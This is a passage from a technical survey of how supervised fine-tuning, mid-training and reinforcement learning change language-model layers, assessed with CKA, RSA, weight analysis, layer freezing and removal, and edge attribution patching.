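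$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100 + 0.99^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{100}{100.98}} \approx 0.995$$

A direction that varied slightly on every token, with the same variance of 0.99, would also give a score of exactly 0.995, which most readers would take to mean that fine-tuning had hardly affected the layer. RSA does no better. If the original directions are normally distributed, RSA with cosine similarity is about 0.998, because the feature is active on both tokens in only one pair in 10,000.

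More generally, a feature with strength $s$ on a share $p$ of tokens has variance $v = s^2 p(1-p)$, and CKA is $\sqrt{100/(100+v^2)}$.

| Share of tokens | Strength | Variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.99995 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.0 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 30 | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 0.10 |

A CKA near 1 therefore rules out a new independent feature that is common or extremely strong, but a rare new feature can be strong without lowering CKA much. This matters for alignment because behaviours such as refusal may depend on features that are active in few contexts. A very rare feature might not even appear in the sample. If it is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 tokens has about a 61% chance of missing it entirely.

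The reason is that CKA weights each direction by its variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the score in terms of principal components, which are the independent directions of variation in each set of activations, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

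Here $\lambda_X^i$ is proportional to the variance of component $i$ in $X$, and $u_X^i$ is a unit-length vector listing how strongly each input activates that component. The squared inner product measures how well a component in one model matches a component in the other. Components with large variance dominate both the numerator and the denominator.

Small changes also have a disproportionately small effect on the score. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that $1 - \text{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in the centred table of dot products. The study compares language models using fingerprints built from their attention. In one case, the table for a merged derivative of Llama-2-7B differed from the original's by 5.6%, yet CKA was 0.9992. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which measures how system prompts change a model's activations, derives a similar bound.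 It counts a layer as affected if its average CKA with the no-prompt case falls below 0.95. By the *AttnDiff* bound, that requires the table to change by at least about 16%.

### Deleting most of a representation

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a real representation they could remove before CKA changed noticeably. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between BERT models pretrained from different random weights.

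CKA reached this threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, detected the change after about 85% of the components had been deleted, when probe accuracy was 70%. A weighted form of CCA detected it after about 55% had been deleted, when accuracy was 75%. But this form of CCA also scored the same layer in two differently initialised models as less similar than any two layers within one model.

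*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on image networks and found an average threshold of 99% for CKA. These percentages depend heavily on the baseline, which here is the distance between two separately pretrained models. Such models differ a lot, so only a large change exceeds that distance. Two fine-tuning runs from the same base model would probably differ less, so CKA should detect smaller changes if the distance between those runs were the baseline.

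Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores track differences in behaviour. They used 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of sentence pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. For each copy, they measured how far its representations were from those of the most accurate copy and how much lower its accuracy was. The rank correlation between the two was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for weighted CCA. On two other tests, about antonyms and numbers, no score's correlation reached 0.25. CKA did best at distinguishing layers at different depths, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91. CKA thus seems better suited to locating where two models differ broadly than to predicting how their behaviour differs.

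Switching to Procrustes would help only a little with the rare feature. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of a changed component's variance, while a score closely related to Procrustes depends on the variance itself. For a feature with strength 10 on 0.1% of tokens, the Procrustes-related score falls by about 0.0005, which is ten times as much as CKA falls but still too little to notice.

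### When a few inputs control the score

CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when one group of inputs moves far away from the rest. Take a copy of $X$, choose a subset $S$ containing a share $\rho$ of the inputs (at most half), and shift all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between $X$ and the shifted copy approaches

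$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. If $S$ is a single outlier among 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001, so CKA can come close to zero even though the other 9,999 points have exactly the same arrangement as before.

They confirmed this on an image network. Moving one class of images away from the others brought CKA close to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered representations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving just one image out of 10,000 had the same effect, but only at much larger distances. They then trained the network to produce patterns of CKA scores they chose, including one shaped like a Christmas tree, while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers score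 as similar or all as different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%.

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such goal, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. However, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* treats a low CKA as definitive evidence that training has fundamentally altered the relations between inputs. This interpretation is too strong, given the outlier result.

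A few inputs can dominate the score without anyone intending it, as happens in large image networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that very wide or deep networks contain long runs of layers whose representations are almost identical according to CKA. One principal component accounted for most of the variance in these layers, so CKA approaches $\langle u_X^1, u_Y^1 \rangle^2$, which compares only the first principal component of each layer. Removing this component from the activations almost eliminated the pattern.

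A follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced the component to a small group of images that produced unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another network with the same design. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the pattern in all three networks checked, and in one of them 1% was enough. If a language model gives a few tokens much longer vectors than the rest, a layer's CKA could mainly reflect those tokens. Recomputing the score without the longest vectors is an easy way to check.

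### Too few inputs

With few inputs and many neurons, the standard CKA formula gives high scores even to unrelated data. Each token has a large dot product with itself in both models, whatever the models have learned. In high-dimensional random data these diagonal entries far outweigh the others, so any two tables look alike. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for two random matrices with $N$ inputs, which for equal numbers of neurons $P$ simplifies to

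$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

For a layer with 4,096 neurons, two sets of noise would score about 0.80 with 1,000 tokens, 0.45 with 5,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their bias should be smaller. However, a reader can't tell how much smaller from the score alone.

Murphy and colleagues showed that this can mislead researchers. They compared image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. With one type of recording, standard CKA was the same whether they matched each picture with the right brain response or shuffled the responses. A debiased version, which Kornblith and colleagues had already recommended, correctly gave about zero for the shuffled data. This version sets the diagonal entries to zero and corrects for the remaining bias, so its scores can be slightly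 negative. RSA avoids the problem because it leaves out the diagonal.

Debiasing doesn't remove sampling noise. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 images, and checked this by recomputing it on 500 random subsets. A version of CKA that gives more weight to small distances needed 30,000 images to stabilize.

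### Baselines that make a score interpretable

A CKA of 0.95 between a base model and its fine-tuned version is hard to interpret without baseline scores. Researchers can get one baseline by shuffling the tokens in one model, so that any remaining similarity is an artefact, and another by comparing the base model with an untrained network of the same design. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on different datasets were much more similar to each other than to untrained ones. But Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks, even though the features in those layers looked completely different. High similarity in early layers may therefore come partly from the network's design and the inputs rather than from what the models have learned.

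The top of the scale should be the similarity between repeated training runs. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned a model twice on the same task with different random seeds, then compared the resulting models with each other and with the original. If the two fine-tuned models have a CKA of 0.99 with each other at some layer and 0.95 with the base model, fine-tuning has changed that layer consistently. If they also have only 0.95 with each other, the difference from the base model could be mostly random variation. Merchant and colleagues repeated BERT's pretraining itself three times, because RSA can pick up signals that are unrelated to a model's behaviour.

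Another useful baseline for an aligned model would be the same base model trained for equally long on ordinary text. This would separate the effect of learning to be an assistant from the effect of further training in general. As with probes, both models should receive identical prompts, including some that cover the situations alignment is meant to affect. Merchant and colleagues found larger changes on text like the fine-tuning data than on Wikipedia sentences, so a test on Wikipedia alone could easily understate what an assistant has learned about handling requests.

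## Which layers change, from BERT to chat and reasoning models

In most comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version, the two differ most in their upper layers, which fits the layer claim. But they can start to diverge anywhere from a third of the way up to near the top, depending on the model, the training and the input text. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can raise a model's test scores considerably while CKA stays close to 1 at every layer.

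### Encoders fine-tuned on single tasks

Merchant and colleagues used RSA to compare each of the 12 layers in their fine-tuned BERT models with the same layer of the original, on sentences from Wikipedia. Training on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, changed the model least, and even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 (±0.02) to the original. The question-answering model, trained on SQuAD, stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

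The MNLI figure may understate how much that model changed. The model predicts from a single vector, that of a special classifier token at the start of the input, but Merchant and colleagues sampled tokens at random. Fine-tuning on MNLI therefore affects most of the compared vectors less directly than fine-tuning on SQuAD or parsing, where the vectors of ordinary words feed the output directly.

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) used linear CKA to measure how fine-tuning changed BERT and XLNet, a model that learns to predict words in shuffled orders. The four fine-tuning tasks were MNLI, matching questions to sentences that contain the answer, spotting duplicate questions and judging sentiment. The top layers again changed most, as did their attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

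The changes also depended on the task. In BERT, the top layers of the sentiment model were distinctive, perhaps because sentiment was the only task that used single sentences instead of pairs. In XLNet, fine-tuning on any task made the top layers very different from every layer of the models trained on the other tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that XLNet's representations become highly specific to the task.

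Phang and colleagues found the starkest changes. They fine-tuned the encoders RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on twelve tasks for up to 10,000 steps each, then computed CKA for the classifier token alone on each task's validation examples. They compared each layer with its counterpart and with every other layer.

In the original 24-layer ALBERT, the similarity between two layers fell gradually with the distance between them. After the model was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, its layers split into two clusters. The first 10 or so resembled each other and the layers of the original model, while the last 14 or so resembled each other but no layer of the original. Almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model had this structure, usually with a sharper boundary in RoBERTa.

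Two ALBERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds had similar late layers, so random variation between runs can't explain the split. Fine-tuning must have changed those layers in a consistent way.

ELECTRA was the exception. In many tasks, its later layers, up to the second-to-last, were highly dissimilar to one another, and only three tasks produced even a faint version of the two clusters. Phang and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the reason. RoBERTa and ALBERT learn to fill in masked words from a large vocabulary, while ELECTRA learns to make a yes-or-no judgment about whether each token has been replaced. ELECTRA's results show that late layers don't always converge on one shared representation of the task, but they aren't evidence that its upper layers changed less than its lower ones.

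Large changes near the top are unsurprising in these encoders. A sentiment classifier needs its final vector to separate positive from negative, and no longer needs it for pretraining tasks such as filling in masked words. A chat model still predicts the next token from the same vocabulary as its base model, so its top layers would probably change less. The encoder results are therefore a poor guide to how much alignment changes a model, though they may still correctly indicate which layers change most.

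### Chat models after supervised fine-tuning

Most chat models have been through several kinds of training, so it is hard to attribute a difference to any one kind. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, therefore chose models whose developers had released a version with supervised fine-tuning alone. They used Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

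In the largest model, OLMo2-32B, CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The visible change is thus limited to roughly the top eighth of the model and is far smaller than in the encoders' late layers.

Part of this closeness may come from the method. Zhao and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text before computing CKA. In a text of 200 tokens, a change to one token's vector shifts the average by only 1/200 of the change's size. If fine-tuning mainly alters the vector just before the model starts its answer, averaging hides most of the effect.

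CKA also ignores any shift that is the same for all inputs, because it subtracts the mean. An assistant could plausibly have such a shift, for example a constant signal to answer instead of continuing the text. Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of shift separately, as the distance between the two models' average activations. The distance stayed below 1 for most layers, then rose above 12 within the last five.

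The change is smaller than that jump suggests, because activations in both the base and the fine-tuned models grow sharply in roughly the last fifth of the layers, so the same relative shift produces a larger distance there. Dividing the distance by the typical length of the vectors would make it easier to interpret. Still, the shift and the fall in CKA both appear near the top, and the shift can't be a side effect of the fall in CKA because they measure separate things.

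### Mid-training and reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied this stage in *PRISM* by training base models on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science, general web text and some chat. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a program checking the model's answers to mathematics problems.

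This training is mainly meant to improve reasoning, and it is not alignment in the sense of the LIMA experiment, which used about 36,000 times fewer tokens. It is useful here because it shows what layer profiles look like when training adds a great deal, and because it separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the previous stage.

The team computed linear CKA for three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H, which combines attention with another mechanism, Mamba. They used 200 texts each from Wikipedia, the web corpus C4 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Like Zhao and colleagues, they averaged the vectors within each text.

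Mid-training changed the models in different places:

- Granite changed most at its last layer, layer 40, where CKA with the base model was about 0.63 on mathematics and 0.89 on both Wikipedia and C4.
- Nemotron-H fell to about 0.41 at layer 48 of 52 on mathematics, then recovered to 0.75 at the last layer. On Wikipedia, its last layer scored about 0.93.
- LLaMA reached its lowest point, about 0.71, at layer 29 of 32 and on C4. On mathematics it fell only to about 0.78. Its last layer recovered to about 0.90.

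Where the scores recovered, later layers may have partly cancelled the earlier difference. Both versions of a model may also become more similar again because each must end with a vector that the output step can turn into next-token probabilities. Comparing only the last layers of Nemotron-H would considerably underestimate the change.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, barely changed the models' representations. The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer between the models before and after this stage, and their accuracy on 200 held-out competition-style problems.

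| Model | Wikipedia | C4 | GSM8K | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

LLaMA and Nemotron-H each gained more than 21 percentage points, although no layer's CKA fell below 0.999.

The scores need some caution because using so few texts can inflate CKA. By the approximation for random data given earlier, two unrelated sets of noise with 4,096 neurons and 200 inputs would have a CKA of about 0.95. To check stability, Runwal and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of the 200 texts and found standard deviations of at most 0.0001, but resampling can't remove this bias. The bias can't explain the whole result, however, because the same method gave scores as low as 0.41 for mid-training.

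Weight changes also support superficial alignment. In Granite and Nemotron-H, mid-training changed more than 90% of the parameters by at least 1%, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5% by that much. The overall change was 370 to 580 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in mid-training.

Runwal and colleagues interpret this to mean that mid-training sets up the representations and reinforcement learning makes adjustments within them. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, the weights changed about as little, but the models improved much less, and scores on the hardest mathematics test stayed near zero.

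This could support the superficial alignment hypothesis, since it suggests that the last stage depends on abilities the model already has. But mid-trained Granite also learned to solve some programming problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts before. That could still reflect better access to an existing ability, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 16 about 85% of the time.

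### The same models on different inputs

A layer profile can look quite different depending on the texts used to compare the two models. Merchant and colleagues tested this in BERT by repeating their comparison with unseen MNLI sentence pairs for the MNLI model and unseen questions and passages for the SQuAD model. In both cases, the upper layers diverged much more from the original model than they did on Wikipedia text.

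Merchant and colleagues tested whether this difference came from the input format, since the Wikipedia sentences were single and the task examples were pairs. The trends were similar when they used only the first sentence of each MNLI pair and only the question from SQuAD. They conclude that the fine-tuned model changes how it represents text like its training data and otherwise behaves more like the original.

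This helps explain why the encoder studies found different amounts of change. Wu and colleagues measured all their models on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of grammatically annotated English that was not the training data for any of the four tasks. Phang and colleagues used examples from the tasks themselves and looked only at the classifier token, two choices that were likely to bring out larger changes.

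Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found the same dependence in a chat model. They compared the 42-layer base model Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, using a score based on nearest neighbours. For each text $x$, they found the 10 other texts whose last-token vectors were closest to its own in the base model, $N_{\text{base}}(x)$, and did the same in the chat model. For $n$ texts, the score is the average share of neighbours in common:

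$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{10\,n}\sum_x \big|N_{\text{base}}(x) \cap N_{\text{chat}}(x)\big|$$

On web text, the two models had similar neighbours at corresponding layers from bottom to top. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the overlap was much lower in the later layers. Testing only on web text would have suggested that instruction tuning barely affected any layer.

Using the last token probably sharpens this contrast. At the end of an instruction, the chat model is about to answer, while the base model may be about to continue the prompt. At the end of a news excerpt, both models have much the same task. The averaging in the OLMo2 study would obscure differences at this position, which may be one reason its CKA remained so high.

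Unlike CKA, the overlap score is also sensitive to tiny movements when many texts are almost equally close to $x$, because these movements can change which texts rank among the nearest 10. A large drop in overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the representations have moved far, and we can't conclude from it that instruction tuning changed Gemma more than it changed OLMo2.

High overlap on web text is weak evidence too, because models with no shared training can also have many neighbours in common. For one web text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had 7 of their 10 nearest neighbours in common, out of 2,047 candidates, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Many of those neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so a superficial feature of the text may have produced the overlap.

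When Wolfram and Schein gave different models random strings of characters, the early and late layers often produced the same neighbours because they grouped strings by their last few characters. For instance, two strings ending in "Uc" would usually count as close. Models can therefore score as similar because the inputs contain little else to represent.

In the PRISM study, LLaMA's CKA was lowest on web text (C4), although mid-training was meant chiefly to improve mathematics, code and science. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that differences are always largest on text that resembles the training data, though the training mixture did include general web pages, so C4 was not wholly unlike it. Runwal and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' original pretraining data may play a part, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to its composition.

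The Gemma result is ambiguous evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. A model that had only learned when to adopt an assistant's style would process instructions differently but web text the same as before, and so would a model that had learned a new skill and used it only on request. None of the six studies used a set of harmful requests as input, so their profiles provide little evidence about which layers change when a model learns to refuse.

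### How far "mostly the upper layers" holds

The phrase covers very different shares of a model's layers. In OLMo2-32B, the clear drop is in the last 8 of 64 layers, or about 12%. In the SQuAD-trained BERT, it is in the last 5 of 12, or 42%, and in ALBERT the late cluster takes up about 14 of 24, or 58%. The phrase doesn't fit BERT trained on parsing, which was affected from about a third of the way up. It also doesn't fit Gemma on web text or reinforcement learning in the PRISM models, where no group of layers stands out.

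In other cases the phrase is right but incomplete. LLaMA and Nemotron-H had their lowest scores about nine-tenths of the way up the layers, not at the end. A test that retrained only the last layer or two of these models could miss much of the change.

Some of the tendency may have little to do with fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that lower layers are more alike than higher ones even across models with different designs, probably because every model starts from the same words, and that the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of untrained ones. These results suggest that high similarity near the input is partly to be expected between any two language models. However, when Wolfram and Schein compared 24 newer models on web text with their neighbour score, similarity was about the same at every depth, so the late drop in Gemma on instructions is not just a general property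 of late layers.

A common explanation for this tendency is that training acts most strongly near the top. The error signal starts at the output and can weaken as it passes down through the layers, so the lower layers get smaller updates. Merchant and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all mention some version of this explanation. Zhao and colleagues also have direct evidence for it. When they fine-tuned OLMo2-13B on a separate task, the change in the attention weights grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last.

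ALBERT shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Its layers share one set of weights, so fine-tuning changes the weights of layer 1 and layer 24 by the same amount. Yet its representations stayed close to the original only in the early layers. The difference must have built up from layer to layer through the running sum.

The same build-up may explain why Granite's CKA with its base model was lowest at the last layer, even though mid-training changed weights throughout the network, with some variation between layers.

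## Whether the layers that change most are the ones that matter

A layer's representations can differ greatly from the base model's even if the layer itself learned little and has little effect on the answer. Similarity scores don't measure how much a layer learned or how much it affects the answer, so researchers have also compared the models' weights, stopped some layers from changing during fine-tuning, removed layers afterwards and corrupted individual connections. In models fine-tuned on single tasks, the layers that change most are often dispensable, and a layer that hardly changes can be one of the most important.

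### How early changes reach later layers

Let $f_k(h)$ be what layer $k$ of the base model adds to the running sum when its input is $h$, and let $f'_k(h')$ be the same for the fine-tuned model. The layer's contribution to the difference between the models has two parts:

$$f'_k(h') - f_k(h) = \underbrace{f'_k(h') - f_k(h')}_{\text{new weights}} + \underbrace{f_k(h') - f_k(h)}_{\text{new input}}$$

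Layer $k$'s contribution can change after fine-tuning because of what the layer itself learned, and also because changes in earlier layers alter its input. The second effect occurs even if fine-tuning left layer $k$ unchanged. The total difference at any layer is the sum of these changes across all the layers up to it, and RSA and CKA compare only the resulting vectors.

Suppose fine-tuning a 24-layer model makes every layer add a small difference of the same size, while the representation vectors stay roughly the same length from layer to layer. The representation at layer 24 then moves 24 times as far as the one at layer 1 if the differences all point the same way, and about 5 times as far if they point in unrelated directions. In both cases the top layers would look the most changed, although fine-tuning changed each layer's contribution by the same amount.

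Larger gradients near the output, mentioned earlier as a likely cause of this pattern, could concentrate learning in the top layers even if lower layers would have worked better for the task. In ongoing work on XLNet, for example, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the middle layers brought larger gains.

### Changes in the weights

Comparing weights avoids the problem of carried-over changes. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) does this for three Qwen2.5 base models and Llama-3.1-8B, which range from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It compares each base model with an instruction-tuned version and with a version trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

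Their method, singular value decomposition, writes a weight matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions and those of $U$ are output directions. The matrix scales each input direction by its singular value in $\Sigma$ and maps it to the matching output direction. He and Cao divided each singular value after post-training by its counterpart in the base model.

The ratios were almost the same in every layer. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the ratio for one type of attention matrix averaged 0.907 across the layers, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the averages for the other six types of matrix were between 0.902 and 0.908. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, all seven averages were between 0.995 and 0.998. The one exception was in the reasoning models, where the singular values of the matrix that produces each attention block's output grew by 36% to 41%,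 but again by nearly the same factor in every layer. He and Cao also compared two Qwen models with the same design but different pretraining data, and found a standard deviation of 0.173 for the first type of attention matrix.

By this measure, the changes from post-training aren't concentrated in the top layers. But the measure is weak evidence of where the model learned something, because the exact singular values hardly seem to matter. When He and Cao replaced the singular values of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the base model's multiplied by 0.9, its accuracy went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K and from 65.5% to 61.7% on a harder mathematics test.

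They conclude that the main effect of post-training is in the directions, and that it rotates the input and output directions together:

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (U Q)(\alpha \Sigma)(V Q)^\top$$

Here $Q$ is a rotation and $\alpha$ is the common scaling factor. As evidence, they reset the directions on one side of the attention matrices to the base model's and left the other side rotated. Accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks, and applying the matching rotation restored most of it. This shows that the two sides have to match, but not that the rotation contains what the model learned. If all the singular values in a matrix were equal, the two copies of $Q$ would cancel and the rotation would leave the weights unchanged. When singular values are close together, a large rotation can change the weights very little.

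The ratio can also be even across layers while the weights change more near the top, because rotating a matrix's singular vectors changes its entries without changing its singular values. In the OLMo2-13B experiment described earlier, the change in the attention weights roughly doubled from the early layers to the last. Together, the two findings suggest that post-training alters weights throughout the network, perhaps somewhat more near the top.

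### Training only some of the layers

Freezing a layer, or keeping its pretrained weights fixed during fine-tuning, tests whether the layer needs to change. Merchant and colleagues froze BERT's embeddings and bottom layers, fine-tuned the rest, and repeated this with more layers frozen each time.

On MNLI, accuracy did not drop much until freezing reached the last two of the 12 layers. On SQuAD, performance dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change. Parsing performance dropped with fewer layers frozen than on either of those tasks. This order matches the RSA profiles, in which MNLI had the shallowest changes and parsing the deepest, so the similarity scores gave some indication of how many layers must change for each task.

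Merchant and colleagues also removed BERT's upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers were enough for performance comparable to the full model's on MNLI, and five were enough on SQuAD, but parsing again needed more. They infer that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing.

The two MNLI results make it hard to argue that the task belongs in any particular part of the network. A couple of trainable layers at the top can learn it with the pretrained layers below them fixed. The bottom three layers can also learn it with no layers above them, although they barely change when the whole model is fine-tuned.

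Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on their four tasks with either no layers frozen, the bottom six frozen, or the top six frozen.

| Model | Frozen layers | Sentiment (SST-2) | MNLI | Answer matching (QNLI) | Duplicate questions (QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 92.43 | 84.05 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| BERT | Bottom six | 93.00 | 84.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| BERT | Top six | 91.97 | 82.53 | 90.13 | 90.61 |
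| XLNet | None | 93.92 | 85.97 | 90.35 | 90.55 |
| XLNet | Bottom six | 93.92 | 85.64 | 90.99 | 89.02 |
| XLNet | Top six | 93.12 | 84.84 | 87.88 | 90.75 |

Training only the upper layers barely reduced performance on most tasks and avoided more than half of the back-propagation. Wu and colleagues present this as a practical use of their similarity scores, since they could freeze the layers that change least.

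But freezing the top six layers also lowered scores only slightly. BERT lost at most 1.5 points and XLNet at most 2.5, and on duplicate questions XLNet did better with its top layers frozen than with its bottom layers frozen. When the top layers couldn't change, the lower ones learned the tasks nearly as well. A layer profile from ordinary fine-tuning therefore shows where the changes appeared in that run, but other layers might have done the same job.

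Some of these differences are too small to interpret. If the team tested sentiment on the dataset's 872 validation sentences, BERT's improvement from 92.43 to 93.00 is only five more correct answers.

### Removing layers after fine-tuning

Phang and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, then removed layers without further training. They fed the classifier token's vector from an intermediate layer straight to the trained output step, skipping the layers above. RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge Yelp reviews scored 96.1 with all its layers and 95.5 without the top four. ALBERT could lose an even larger share of its layers on many tasks.

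These late layers differed most from the original model, but they also closely resembled one another, which may explain why removing them did little harm. Suppose that layer 8 of a 12-layer model detects that a review is positive and adds this information to the running sum. If layers 9 to 12 add nothing important, the information stays there. The representations at all four layers then differ greatly from those in the base model, which never added it, yet removing the layers does little harm. Phang and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that later layers may learn to do almost nothing once an earlier layer has solved the task.

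Fine-tuning was still essential. Training only a new output step on intermediate vectors from the original model gave very poor performance at every layer. The useful changes must therefore have happened below the removed layers.

This doesn't contradict Merchant and colleagues' finding that BERT needs some trainable layers at the top. They froze the lower layers, so only the top layers could learn the task, whereas Phang and colleagues let every layer learn.

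In ELECTRA, by contrast, the late layers did not resemble one another, and removing almost any number of the top layers made performance extremely poor. Retraining the output step helped only partly, so these layers were probably still useful. Similarity among a fine-tuned model's late layers therefore seems to be a better guide to whether they can be removed than their distance from the base model.

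Phang and colleagues also skipped layers in the middle of RoBERTa. Skipping any single layer often made little or no difference. The main exception was the first layer, where skipping badly hurt performance on several tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The first layer's representations stay close to the original model's after fine-tuning, so a layer that changes little can still be important.

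The results of these removal tests may not apply to chat models. A classifier makes a single judgement, which an intermediate layer can be enough to determine, but a chat model may need its top layers to turn an internal result into the right word.

### Tracing which connections affect the answer

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, directly compared how much each layer changes during fine-tuning with how much it matters. They fine-tuned all the weights of each of four text-generating models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B) on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English–French translation.

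To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching. This treats the model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$ stands for the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$. The method has five steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a normal input, such as "a sometimes tedious film".
2. Run it again on a corrupted input that lacks the key information. Here, a mask replaces "tedious". For question answering the mask covers the answer in the passage, and for translation it covers every English word.
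3. Choose a score $\mathcal{L}$ for the model's answer. Li and colleagues used the logit of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one, summed over the tokens in longer answers.
4. For each edge, calculate how much the input to $v$ would change if $u$'s contribution came from the corrupted run. Call this change $\Delta a_v$.
5. Estimate the effect on the score by multiplying this change by the gradient, which gives how fast the score responds to small changes in $v$'s input.

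Averaged over the dataset, the importance of the edge is

$$S_{u \to v} = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_x \big\langle \nabla_{a_v} \mathcal{L}(x),\ \Delta a_{v,x} \big\rangle \Big|$$

If corruption moves $v$'s input by 0.5 in a direction where the score falls by 4 per unit, the estimated effect is a drop of 2. Activation patching, which swaps in the corrupted contribution, would give the exact effect, but it requires a separate run for each edge. The gradient gives estimates for all the edges at once, but these can be poor when the corruption causes a large change, because the gradient only describes the effect of small changes.

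Li and colleagues therefore checked the 400 highest-scoring edges in each model with real patching. Corrupting these edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, while corrupting 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%. The method finds edges that matter more than average, but corrupting random edges did so much damage that importance is probably less concentrated than the scores suggest.

They then added up the scores of the top 400 edges in each layer and compared each total with how much that layer's attention patterns changed. They measured this change as the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' attention, averaged over heads and positions. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. The layers where attention changed most were often not the most important. In a separate comparison using CKA, representations changed most in about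 the last tenth of the layers, where similarity fell to roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

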